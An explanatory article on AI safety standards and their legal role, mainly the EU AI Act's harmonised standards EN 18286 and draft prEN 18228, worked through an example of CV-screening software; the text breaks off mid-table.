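# AI safety standards in 2026 and how they relate to regulation

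## What a standard is, who writes AI standards, and how laws use them

AI safety standards are documents that set out how organisations should manage, build, test or document artificial intelligence (AI) systems to limit the harm those systems can cause. Many come from the same bodies that write standards for medical devices and information security, and following them is usually voluntary. However, legislators have begun to rely on them. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. The Act states its requirements for risky systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", and leaves much of the technical detail to standards. American and Chinese authorities have tied standards to law in other ways.

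"Standard" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Consensus means that no important party maintains its opposition on a substantive point, so it doesn't require unanimity. The European Union's law on standardisation, *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), adds the condition that compliance is not compulsory. A separate law or a contract can still make a particular standard binding.

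Many of the documents people call AI safety standards don't meet this definition. A developer's safety framework, which it publishes to explain how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable models, isn't approved by a recognised body. A guide from a government institute has an official author but isn't put to a consensus vote. Both kinds of document can matter as much in practice as a formal standard, and some laws refer to them.

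### Four kinds of standard

Standards differ in what they cover, and so in what a company shows by following one.

Terminology standards define terms. The basic one for AI is ISO/IEC 22989, on concepts and terminology, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC. According to NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI*, an overview from a Norwegian research centre, other committees can use it when they write their own standards. Shared definitions are useful because two laboratories cannot compare their results on "robustness" if they mean different things by it.

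A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible for AI risks, how staff assess them, what records they keep and how often managers review the arrangements. It does not specify how well any product must perform, so two companies can both conform and sell systems of very different quality.

Product requirements concern the system itself. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has asked for standards on the accuracy of AI systems and on logging, the automatic recording of events while a system runs. A logging standard could require a face-recognition system to record when each search took place and which image produced a match. Neither standard had been published by July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first published standard supporting the AI Act, EN 18286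 on quality management.

A test method describes how to measure something. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is a method for assessing the robustness of neural networks, meaning whether their outputs stay stable when the inputs change slightly. It relies on formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a system's behaviour. An assessor might try to prove that an image classifier gives the same label to every picture within a set distance of the original, which no finite number of trial pictures could establish. A test method need not include a pass mark, so a legislator, a buyer or whoever writes the product requirements may have to decide how robust a network must be.

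### Who writes them

The main international committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and the IEC that covers AI from data and testing to governance. It was created in 2017 and first met in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute runs its secretariat, and ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) listed experts from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China as the leaders of its five main working groups. National standards bodies vote, while other organisations take part as non-voting liaisons. ISO lists the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, among these liaisons. Members of the World Trade Organization must generally use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations.

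The EU recognises three European standards bodies. CEN covers most fields, CENELEC covers electrical engineering, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, covers telecommunications and related technology. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to draft AI standards, including those for the AI Act. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. An agreement between CEN and ISO allows JTC 21 to adopt an international standard unchanged, which the European Commission prefers when the standard fits the Act. Otherwise, JTC 21 writes a new one.

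The central institution in the United States is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government measurement institute. NIST's AI center began as the AI Safety Institute, was renamed CAISI in June 2025, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, drafts many of the country's standards for generative AI.

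### How a consensus standard comes about

ISO develops a standard in six stages. Someone proposes the standard, and the national bodies in the relevant committee have three months to vote on the proposal. It goes ahead if a simple majority of the participating members approve and at least five of them promise active support and nominate experts. A working group then writes successive drafts. Its members act as independent experts and do not represent their countries. When they are satisfied with a draft, it goes to the parent committee, whose national members comment and vote until they agree on the technical content.

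The next stage is the enquiry, in which every ISO member body has three months to vote on the text and collect comments in its own country. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second condition lets countries that are not participating members help block a draft. For example, if participating members vote 20 to 10 in favour and 30 other countries also vote, six negative votes from those countries would bring the total against to 16 out of 60, and the draft would go back to the committee. An approved draft goes to a final two-month yes-or-no ballot under the same rule, and ISO publishes the standard if it passes. When a committee holds all three ballots (proposal, enquiry and final), they take eight months in total, not counting drafting time.

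Standards bodies generally review each published standard at least once every five years, according to *Standards at a glance*, an introductory guide from the AI Standards Hub. The guide adds that standards for fast-changing technologies such as AI will probably need more frequent updates. Standards bodies differ in whom they consult on drafts. ISO and the British body BSI make drafts available for public comment, while some others ask only their members or a selected group.

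A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The request sets a deadline and the requirements the content must meet, and the standards body has a month to accept or refuse it. Commission officials can attend JTC 21's meetings as observers but do not draft the standard. Under Regulation 1025/2012, only delegates of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept the request and whether to adopt the finished text, so a company can supply experts for the drafting but has no vote on adoption.

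The other extra step comes after publication, when the Commission checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard has its special legal effect only once it is cited. The wait can be short. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists EN 18286 as adopted on 12 July 2026 and as a harmonised standard from 14 October. A member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation. The degree of legal protection a company gets from a European AI standard therefore depends on whether the standard is a draft, published or cited.

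Guidance from a government institute is simpler to produce. The institute writes the document, usually asks the public for comments, and then decides for itself what to publish. No national delegations vote, and nobody outside can block the text. NIST works this way on its own guidelines, though its staff also contribute to consensus standards. NIST's page *Super intelligence* (2017), which now uses the US government's official term for AI, lists research, testing and evaluation alongside the development of guidelines and standards. One institute can revise its own guidance faster than dozens of countries can agree on a text, but that guidance rests on the authority of a single government, and a new administration can change it.

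### Who checks that a company conforms

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. The simplest form is self-assessment, in which the maker examines its own work and keeps the evidence. In certification, an outside body examines the work and gives written assurance that it meets the requirements. Accreditation is an official check that the certifying body is competent. This second check is recent for AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1 recorded that SC 42 agreed only in late 2022 to ballot a project on requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems.

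EU law adds the notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments required by EU law. Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, part of the AI Act, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the AI system, and afterwards keeps the quality management system under surveillance. (A provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name.)

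Most providers will never deal with a notified body. The Act's strictest product requirements fall on high-risk AI systems, a set of listed categories that includes software for hiring. In seven of the eight areas on the Act's main list, including hiring, providers assess themselves, as the European Commission's *Article 43* sets out. The exception is biometrics, such as face recognition, where a provider that has fully applied the harmonised standards may choose between self-assessment and an outside assessment by a notified body. The standards are voluntary, but a biometrics provider that has applied them only in part, or not at all, must go to a notified body. So must every biometrics provider if no such standards exist and the Commission has issued no specifications of its own in their place.

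For AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts, the manufacturer follows the procedure in those rules. Some of them let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept that condition and added that including high-risk AI in a product does not by itself require an outside assessor.

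A high-risk system needs a new assessment if it is substantially modified. For a system that continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. Much of this process is not yet in force. The Act applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

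### Five ways a law can use a standard

Legislators can use a standard in a law in several ways, which differ most in what happens to a company that doesn't follow the standard.

| Legal use | How it works | A company that does not follow the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of conformity | Authorities must treat a company that follows the standard as meeting the legal requirements it covers, unless they can show otherwise | may comply by other means, but has to demonstrate that they satisfy the law |
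| Safe harbour | A company that follows a named standard or framework gains a defence or a favourable presumption in a legal dispute | breaks no rule, but goes into the dispute without that protection |
| Mandatory reference | The law orders companies to follow a particular standard | breaks the law |
| Duty to disclose | A company must publish which standards it follows, or how it uses them | breaks no rule if it discloses what the law asks for |
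| Purchasing condition | A buyer, often a public authority, accepts only suppliers that meet the standard | loses that buyer and can sell to others |

The AI Act uses the first option. The European Commission says this shifts the burden of proof, because the authorities must disprove conformity. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements, so a provider can see which of its duties the standard does not cover.

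The AI law that Texas passed in 2025 gives a safe harbour to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management guidance for generative AI or a comparable recognised framework. The NIST guidance is not a consensus standard, and the safe harbour does not require compliance with one.

Mandatory reference is common in China, where some national standards are compulsory, such as the 2025 standard on labels for AI-generated content. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. The law does not specify which standards. Regulation 1025/2012 has provisions on the use of technical specifications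 for information technology in public procurement. A procurement condition binds only those who want the contract, though for a supplier that depends on government work it may differ little from a legal duty.

### Five approaches

Governments, standards bodies and companies have combined these elements in five main ways. In the European approach, legislators adopt broad binding requirements and standards bodies write the details at the Commission's request. The voluntary international approach relies on frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001, that any organisation may adopt. Some laws reward organisations that do. In the measurement approach, government institutes such as NIST's AI center test models and issue guidance. In the industry approach, which includes the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, developers of frontier models set common standards and arrange audits against them. In China,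 the state sets both the tests and the scores needed to pass them.

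## The European approach: standards supply the detail of a binding law

European legislators decide what a high-risk AI system must achieve, and technical experts work out how. The AI Act requires providers to ensure, for instance, that people can oversee the system effectively and that it resists cyberattacks. It doesn't specify how to train the overseers or which attacks to test against. Standards bodies supply that detail, but a provider may use another method if it can show that the method satisfies the Act.

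European legislators have regulated products this way since 1985, when they adopted the New Approach. Until then, many European directives contained the technical specifications themselves, so governments had to negotiate engineering details and amend the law when the engineering changed. The Commission cited this history when the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, questioned it about its role in AI standards.

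The main benefit supporters promise is legal certainty. The European Commission argues that standards with the presumption of conformity give providers a clear way to demonstrate compliance and make legal challenges less likely. It also expects them to build trust among buyers and influence AI rules outside Europe. CEN-CENELEC says harmonised standards "help turn regulation into usable engineering practice". The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* adds that standards should create equal conditions of competition, particularly for small and medium-sized companies.

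The argument about small companies is probably the most persuasive of these. A large company can pay lawyers to work out what an "appropriate level of accuracy" means and to defend their answer, while a start-up would much rather buy a standard that defines it. But the standard only helps if it is more specific than the Act's general terms.

### From request to draft

The Commission made its first standardisation request for the AI Act in 2023, through Implementing Decision C(2023) 3215, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The request, which standards bodies call M/593, covered ten subjects: risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

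The Commission made its first request before legislators agreed the final text of the Act in 2024, so it had to revise the request. The replacement, *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* (M/613, Decision C(2025) 3871), ties the work to the adopted law and its article numbers. It expires on 28 February 2027, about nine months before the first duties for high-risk systems apply. A harmonised standard must by definition be based on a request, so the Commission would presumably have to extend M/613 or issue another request for any work unfinished when M/613 expires.

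JTC 21, whose secretariat is at the Danish standards body, drafts the standards. The Commission's observers, called European Counsellors, attend meetings at every level, including those of the small groups that work on individual texts. They are there to notice early if a draft departs from the Act, since a standard that fails the Commission's final review will have wasted years of work. The Commission also funds some of this work. It has given grants to CEN-CENELEC for the AI Act standards, and a programme called StandICT has distributed over €7 million among more than 900 European experts in information technology standards, an average of roughly €8,000 each.

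The Commission concluded that the existing international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, didn't fit the Act because its goals and definitions differ from those of the Act's quality management system. An organisation can use ISO/IEC 42001 to pursue objectives it chooses itself, whereas the Act requires a system whose purpose is compliance with the Act. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new quality management standard, EN 18286. An annex shows how its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001, so that a company already using the international standard can see what it might reuse.

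### From draft to citation

EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to reach public enquiry. The enquiry opened on 30 October 2025, according to the online reference Longterm Wiki. CEN's *EN 18286* (2026), a catalogue record with part of the draft, lists member bodies from 34 countries. Seven are outside the EU, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Türkiye, so the consultation on the detail of this EU law extended beyond the EU. The draft carried a warning that it could change without notice and should not be referred to as a European Standard.

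CEN and CENELEC were already trying to speed up standardisation. In October 2025 their technical boards adopted what Longterm Wiki describes as exceptional measures, which allow a draft to go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual second ballot, known as the formal vote. EN 18286 seems to have gone through that ballot anyway, since CEN records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC still adopted the standard sooner than some observers expected, on 12 July. Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* had advised compliance managers to prepare for a final version by the end of 2026.

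CEN's rules require its members to adopt a finished European standard as a national standard without altering it, so a provider in Spain and one in Finland work from the same requirements. But a company that adopted EN 18286 in August 2026, before the standard was cited in the Official Journal, had sensible procedures without a presumption of conformity.

The Commission still had to assess the standard. ANEC, a European consumer organisation whose experts had contributed to the standard from the beginning, welcomed its approval in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and expected the citation later in the year. The citation came through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, on harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems. Digital Policy Alert links the decision to the 14 October start date. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es'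 *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

The procedure took just under a year from the opening of the enquiry to the citation, and more than three years from the first request. Delays of this kind led legislators to postpone the high-risk duties.

Read literally, Article 40 means that the citation of EN 18286 gives no presumption for the duty the standard mainly supports, which is to have a quality management system. That duty is in Article 17, in Section 3 of the Act's third chapter. As reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, the presumption for high-risk systems applies to the requirements in Section 2, and the Commission's request likewise refers to Articles 9 to 15.

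Legislators don't seem to have intended this. When the European Union amended the Act in July 2026, it told the Commission to request further standards that would help providers gain a presumption of conformity with both Sections 2 and 3, but it left the original sentence unchanged. An authority would probably struggle to argue that a standard cited for Article 17 has no effect on Article 17, but this can't arise in enforcement until the duty applies, in December 2027 at the earliest.

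### What a provider gains

Suppose a national authority doubts whether a provider of hiring software monitors its product properly after selling it. If the provider has followed a cited standard that covers monitoring, it can produce the records the standard requires, and the authority has to show why they fall short of the Act. A provider that uses its own procedure has to explain why that procedure satisfies the Act's general wording. It may well succeed, but it has to do the work of making that argument and might lose.

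A hiring company that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that its software is accurate enough, because a quality management standard sets no accuracy threshold for hiring tools. A provider will get the full certainty that supporters promise only once the Commission has cited standards for all the relevant requirements.

For biometric systems, the choice of method also affects who checks the system before it goes on sale:

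| What the provider applies | What it has to show | Who may assess a biometric system |
|---|---|---|
| Cited harmonised standards, in full | That it follows them | The provider itself or a notified body |
| Part of a cited standard | That it follows that part, and that it meets the remaining requirements by other means | A notified body |
| Common specifications issued by the Commission | That it follows them | The provider itself or a notified body |
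| Its own method, where common specifications exist | That its method is at least equivalent | A notified body |
| Its own method, where neither standards nor common specifications exist | That its method meets the Act | A notified body |

*Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the relevant annex, lists three checks that a provider makes in a self-assessment. No outsider sees these checks unless an authority asks. First, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. Second, it examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements. Third, it checks that its design process and its monitoring of the system after release match the documentation.

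EN 18286 alone is unlikely to let a biometrics company avoid an outside assessor. The choice in Article 43 depends on standards for the requirements in Section 2, such as accuracy and human oversight. The Commission has until December 2027, when the duties apply, to cite these standards or issue common specifications. It can also cite a standard with a restriction, which withholds the presumption of conformity from part of the text. The provider then needs the notified body only for the restricted part.

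Providers can usually choose any notified body, but the market surveillance authority (the public body that polices products on sale) assesses systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions. Since the 2026 amendments, the European Commission has been responsible for assessing certain systems that its AI Office supervises, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

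Companies may comply without following the standards, but for biometrics, a company with an excellent method of its own must pay for an outside assessment that a competitor can avoid by following them. Supporters could argue that this is reasonable, since somebody should examine an unfamiliar method and the committee has already examined the standard one. That argument is harder to sustain for the other seven areas on the Act's main list, where providers assess themselves whatever method they use. The Commission can extend outside assessment to those areas, but must first consider how well self-assessment is preventing harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

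Legislators have also tried to make the same compliance work count under several laws. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the rules for their type of product at once, which should save them from testing and documenting the same thing twice. Machinery manufacturers may rely on the AI Act's standards until the Commission cites separate ones on AI for machines. A system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them.

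Article 40 also allows harmonised standards for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, but the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models can instead use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Common specifications, the Commission's fallback

The Commission depends on standards bodies that can refuse a request, deliver late or produce something unsuitable. Its fallback is to write the detail itself, in documents called common specifications. The European Commission's *Article 41* sets strict conditions for this. The Commission must first have requested a standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

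- no standards body accepted the request
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline
- they pay too little attention to fundamental rights
- they do not comply with the request.

Common specifications are also allowed only if no standard covering the requirements in question has been cited in the Official Journal and no citation is expected within a reasonable period. A delay would therefore not justify them if the standard is nearly finished.

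Before adopting the specifications, the Commission has to notify the committee of member states that deals with standardisation, consult an advisory forum, and then put the text to a vote of national representatives. A member state that later finds the specifications inadequate can send the Commission a detailed explanation, and the Commission may amend them.

Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Providers are under more pressure to follow them, because a provider that doesn't must justify its alternative as at least equivalent. They are also temporary, because once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements, it must repeal the specifications that overlap with it.

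The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* reported that officials had told EU lawmakers they were not then considering common specifications, even though the standards were late. The headline's "mandatory" is too strong, because providers may justify an alternative. The Commission's reluctance is understandable, since the approach relies on experts outside government for technical knowledge, and the Commission would have to find that knowledge elsewhere to write the specifications itself. But standards committees are under little pressure to finish on time if the Commission is unwilling to use this fallback.

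## What the European standards ask of a provider

EN 18286, on quality management, is the only finished standard written for high-risk systems under the AI Act. The others, including the one on risk management, are still drafts, so a provider preparing now has to work partly from texts that may change.

One example is a small company that sells CV-screening software to employers in several EU countries. The software scores job applications and shows the employer a ranked list. It runs on a language model that the company licenses from a larger developer and has trained further on past hiring decisions. Since the company assesses its own product, its records are the main evidence that the product complies with the Act.

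### Quality as compliance with the law

Article 17 of the Act lists what a provider's quality management system must contain. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft of the standard, turns that list into detailed requirements. The committee changed the text before publication. CEN now describes the standard as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems, a limit that was not in the draft's scope, and other details may also have changed.

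ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, includes customers' expectations in its definition of quality. The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Employers may like the CV software because it fills vacancies quickly, but under this definition it is of poor quality if it treats applicants unlawfully. Smith writes in a newsletter article about the draft, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, that the definition surprises many people who are new to regulatory quality systems.

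The company would need at least these records:

| Article 17 element | What the CV-screening company keeps on file |
|---|---|
| Compliance strategy | The standard or method it uses for each of the Act's requirements, with evidence that its own methods work |
| Design control | A list of what the software must do, and the review that approved it |
| Testing | Test plans with pass marks, and the results |
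| Data management | Where the past hiring decisions came from, who labelled them, and when it deletes them |
| Monitoring after sale | A monitoring plan, and feedback from employers and applicants |
| Incident reporting | A procedure with named contacts, and any reports to authorities |
| Accountability | Who is responsible for each task, up to top management |

The wording of each clause determines how much of this the company has to do. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, which a company can ignore and still conform. In an example about this kind of product, the draft calls it "essential to consult workers and workers' representatives" when developing a system to recruit workers. But the clause it illustrates says only that the provider "should consider" consultation, so the CV company could skip it.

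### Strategy, design and testing

The compliance strategy covers the Act's essential requirements, which the draft puts in seven groups: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy together with robustness and cybersecurity. For each group, the provider records how it complies. Unless it relies on a cited standard or common specifications, it must also justify its measures with objective evidence. The only cited standard covers quality management, so the CV company would currently have to justify its measures for all seven.

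Design control means translating the law into statements about features that engineers can build and test. The draft requires these statements to be complete, unambiguous and consistent with each other. For accuracy, the company might write that the software must shortlist at least 55% of the applicants whom two experienced recruiters both consider qualified. For human oversight, it might write that a recruiter can see the main reasons for a score and move an applicant up or down the list. Before the product goes on sale, somebody has to review these statements, confirm that they cover the law and check that the company can meet them.

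The company then tests whether the software meets its specifications (verification) and whether it does the job it is sold for when employers use it as the instructions describe (validation). If the company wrote its specifications with office jobs in mind, the software might pass verification but fail validation because it ranks nurses badly.

For both kinds of test, CEN-CENELEC's draft requires plans with "numerical limits, ranges" or other suitable measures for accepting the results. The provider chooses the limits and decides how often to repeat validation after release. But the draft requires verification tests to be reproducible and to follow best practice, which should stop a provider from keeping only the best of several test runs.

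Smith explains that the committee was not allowed to leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 lets its users pick controls from a list. The rule evidently limits a provider's choice of topics more than its choice of numbers. The CV company has to test, for example, but can decide that 55% is good enough.

The draft requires documented procedures for every step of data management, from acquiring data to destroying it, but does not specify how representative a dataset must be. The hardest part for the CV company is probably the labels, which come from past hiring decisions. Employers may have made those decisions unfairly, and a model that predicts them accurately may repeat the unfairness.

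The company is also responsible for what it buys. It must document how it selects suppliers, monitor their performance and keep what they supply under the control of its own quality management system. This is hard for a small company that licenses a language model from one of the largest developers, which is unlikely to let it inspect the training data. In practice, the small company will have to rely on whatever documentation the developer provides and on its own tests of the finished product.

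A provider's top management must assign responsibility for the quality system, and someone in a specific role must be accountable for overseeing risk management and approving the measures that reduce risks. The provider may hire a consultant to do the work, but it remains responsible. It must write the quality system's documentation for auditors, in an official EU language, and keep it available to the authorities. Each product also needs its own technical documentation, so a provider with three products needs one set of quality procedures and three technical files.

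### After the sale

Monitoring starts when the product goes on the market and continues until nobody uses it. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires it to be "active and systematic", so the provider can't just wait for complaints. Under the draft, the provider must also use feedback from affected people as well as customers.

A CV-screening company may find this difficult because employers run the software. The company can see how its product ranked applicants but not whom the employer interviewed or hired. Where a provider can't detect problems without its customers, the draft requires it to put monitoring requirements in the instructions for use if they are necessary to reduce risk. For example, the company might tell employers to report every three months how many applicants from different groups they interviewed. The AI Act obliges employers to use high-risk systems according to their instructions.

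Updates need similar planning. If the company intends to retrain the model every quarter, it can describe the expected changes in advance, along with the data, tests and acceptance limits it will use. It can also explain how several updates together might affect the product. Retraining within that plan needn't trigger a new conformity assessment.

Under the draft, a provider must also report a serious incident within two days if it involves critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies, and 15 days in other cases. A breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights counts as a serious incident, so unlawful discrimination by the CV software would normally fall under the 15-day limit. The company may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

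The Act is stricter than the enquiry draft on one point. Article 73 also applies the two-day limit to a "widespread infringement", broadly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The draft's list omits this case. Our CV company sells in several countries, so it would be risky for it to rely on the draft and assume it had 15 days.

### Two meanings of risk

The quality management system must include a risk management system, for which JTC 21 is writing a separate standard, prEN 18228. The international standard ISO 31000 already covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 23894 adapts it to AI. The committee couldn't simply adopt them, mainly because they use "risk" in a different sense from the AI Act.

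ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, and the effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the people who might be harmed are usually outside the company.

The two definitions can lead to opposite decisions about the same fault. Suppose the CV company discovers that its software ranks parents lower after a long career break. Its lawyers estimate a 2% chance each year of losing a discrimination case that would cost €1 million, an expected loss of €20,000 a year. Retraining the model would cost €100,000. A company that considered only its finances could reasonably leave the software alone or buy insurance against the lawsuit. ISO 31000 accepts both options, which it calls retaining and sharing the risk. But insurance would leave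 the applicants just as likely to miss an interview as before.

ISO 31000 lets an organisation choose whether to make fair treatment of applicants one of its objectives, and many would, but Article 9 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If ISO 31000 had been adopted, a company could have followed it in full without doing what the Act requires.

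CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18228, follows the product safety tradition. Its scope excludes the management of "risk faced by organizations", and an annex deals with ISO 31000. Several of its definitions come from standards and guides for medical devices, whose makers have long had to show that any remaining risk to patients is acceptable.

Medical device standards didn't fit either, because they cover injury but not rights. The draft defines harm as damage to people's health or "interference with fundamental rights". Damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure counts only when it can lead to one of those. Including rights makes the committee's task considerably harder, because engineers have decades of data on how often a pump fails and what happens to the patient, but no comparable record of how often a ranking algorithm discriminates.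 The protection of rights also varies between countries. The draft has an annex on this variation and on how to set acceptance criteria for interference with rights.

### From hazard to acceptable risk

The draft went to enquiry in May 2026, and the German public consultation closed on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN. The draft describes a cycle that a provider repeats throughout a product's life.

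The provider first sets criteria for acceptable risk, before it knows how its product performs. This order makes sense because a company that already has its test results will be tempted to choose criteria its product just meets. The CV company decides that the shortlisting rates for qualified applicants with and without a long career break may differ by at most five percentage points. It chooses five because experienced recruiters produced a gap of six points when they reviewed the same applications without the software.

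**Identify hazards.** The company first describes what the software is for and how employers might foreseeably misuse it, for example by rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading the applications. It then looks for hazards (potential sources of harm) and hazardous situations (in which people are exposed to those hazards). Here the hazard is that the model has learned from past decisions that applicants with career breaks tend to be rejected. The hazardous situation arises when an employer uses the ranking to decide whom to interview. The harm is that a qualified woman misses an interview because she took parental leave.

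To estimate the risk, the company tests the software on 10,000 applications from qualified people, half of whom have had a career break of more than a year. The software shortlists 60% of those without a break and 42% of those with one, a gap of 18 points. If 10,000 qualified people with career breaks apply through the software each year, about 1,800 fewer of them are shortlisted than would be at the 60% rate.

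Severity is harder to express as a number, and the draft of EN 18286, which takes its definition from prEN 18228, doesn't require one. The company has to consider the nature of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. Missing one interview is usually a modest harm. It becomes more serious if many employers use the same software, because the same applicant may then miss an interview with each of them, and she will rarely find out why.

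**Evaluate it.** The company compares the estimate with its criteria. Eighteen points is far above five, so it has to act.

The draft contains a hierarchy of controls, and Article 9 of the Act sets the order. A provider must first remove or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds protective measures for the remaining risk, and finally gives users information and, where appropriate, training. The CV company retrains its model without the employment dates that reveal a career break. It also marks applicants just below the cut-off so that a recruiter reads their applications in full. Its instructions tell employers never to reject people on the score alone. The instructions come last because they only work if recruiters follow them.

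**The provider then judges the gap that remains.** In a repeat test on the same number of applications, the software shortlists 58% of people without a career break and 55% of people with one. The three-point gap is within the limit, but about 300 of the 10,000 applicants would still lose out each year.

A pass mark is of little use unless the test plan also fixes the sample size. With 5,000 applications in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the measured gap of three points runs from about one point to just under five, so the company can reasonably say that it meets its own limit. With 1,000 in each group, the interval would extend beyond seven points, and the same gap would be much weaker evidence that the company meets the limit.

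The company must also judge the overall residual risk, which is all the remaining risks taken together. Suppose it finds further gaps of three points for older applicants and for people who studied abroad. Each is within the limit. But an older applicant who studied abroad and took a career break might face all three disadvantages, and if they add up, her chance of reaching the shortlist falls by nine points.

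After release, the company collects information from the system's use, reviews it and decides whether to act. If employers' reports show a gap of eight points for nursing jobs, where career breaks are common, the company returns to the analysis and may have to retrain the model again or stop offering it for those jobs.

All of this goes into a risk management file. For the career-break risk, the file would contain the criterion and the evidence behind it, both sets of test results, the three controls and the reasons for accepting the remaining gap. An authority that questioned the product would probably start with this file.

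### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The company chose the five-point limit, which is the most important number in the example. CEN-CENELEC's draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The draft of EN 18286 also leaves the provider to set the pass marks for tests.

The standards leave providers to set their own criteria because they have to cover hiring software, exam scoring and the control of power grids, and no single limit could suit them all. Writing limits for each product would take a committee many more years, and some of the numbers would be out of date by the time they were published. Medical device makers also set their own criteria under their risk management standard.

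However, two companies can follow the same standard and accept different levels of risk. If a competitor of the CV company allows a gap of ten points, it could stop after a cheaper fix that left a gap of eight. Its paperwork might be just as complete, and both companies would say they had managed the risk.

Providers must, however, have objective evidence for their criteria and take account of the state of the art, which the draft defines as generally accepted good practice at the time. This doesn't necessarily include the latest research. The requirement rules out eccentric limits, but it could also protect a whole industry with low standards, because a gap of ten points looks like good practice if every competitor allows one.

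The CV company's evidence has a similar weakness. It chose a limit of five points because human recruiters did slightly worse. An applicant could fairly object that discrimination by recruiters doesn't justify allowing it in software. Ordinary discrimination law also applies, and a court might find against an employer even if its software is well within the provider's limit.

A standard for a single field can set a numerical threshold. In 1978 American agencies adopted a rule of thumb for hiring, under which a selection rate for one group below four-fifths of the highest group's rate was generally evidence of adverse impact. The CV software failed that test before retraining, with a ratio of 42/60, or 70%, and passes it now with a ratio of about 95%. The rule is crude, since it would accept a gap of 12 points when the higher rate is 60%, but a judge, an applicant and a provider can all apply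 it and get the same answer. A European standard for hiring software could include a similar rule, though a general standard for all high-risk systems probably can't.

### The other drafts

The remaining drafts deal with particular requirements of the Act and might supply some of the missing numbers. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed the main ones in July. By then, CEN had submitted the cybersecurity draft to enquiry. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) records a later German consultation on human oversight.

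| Draft | Subject | AI Act article | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Submitted to enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development in July 2026 |
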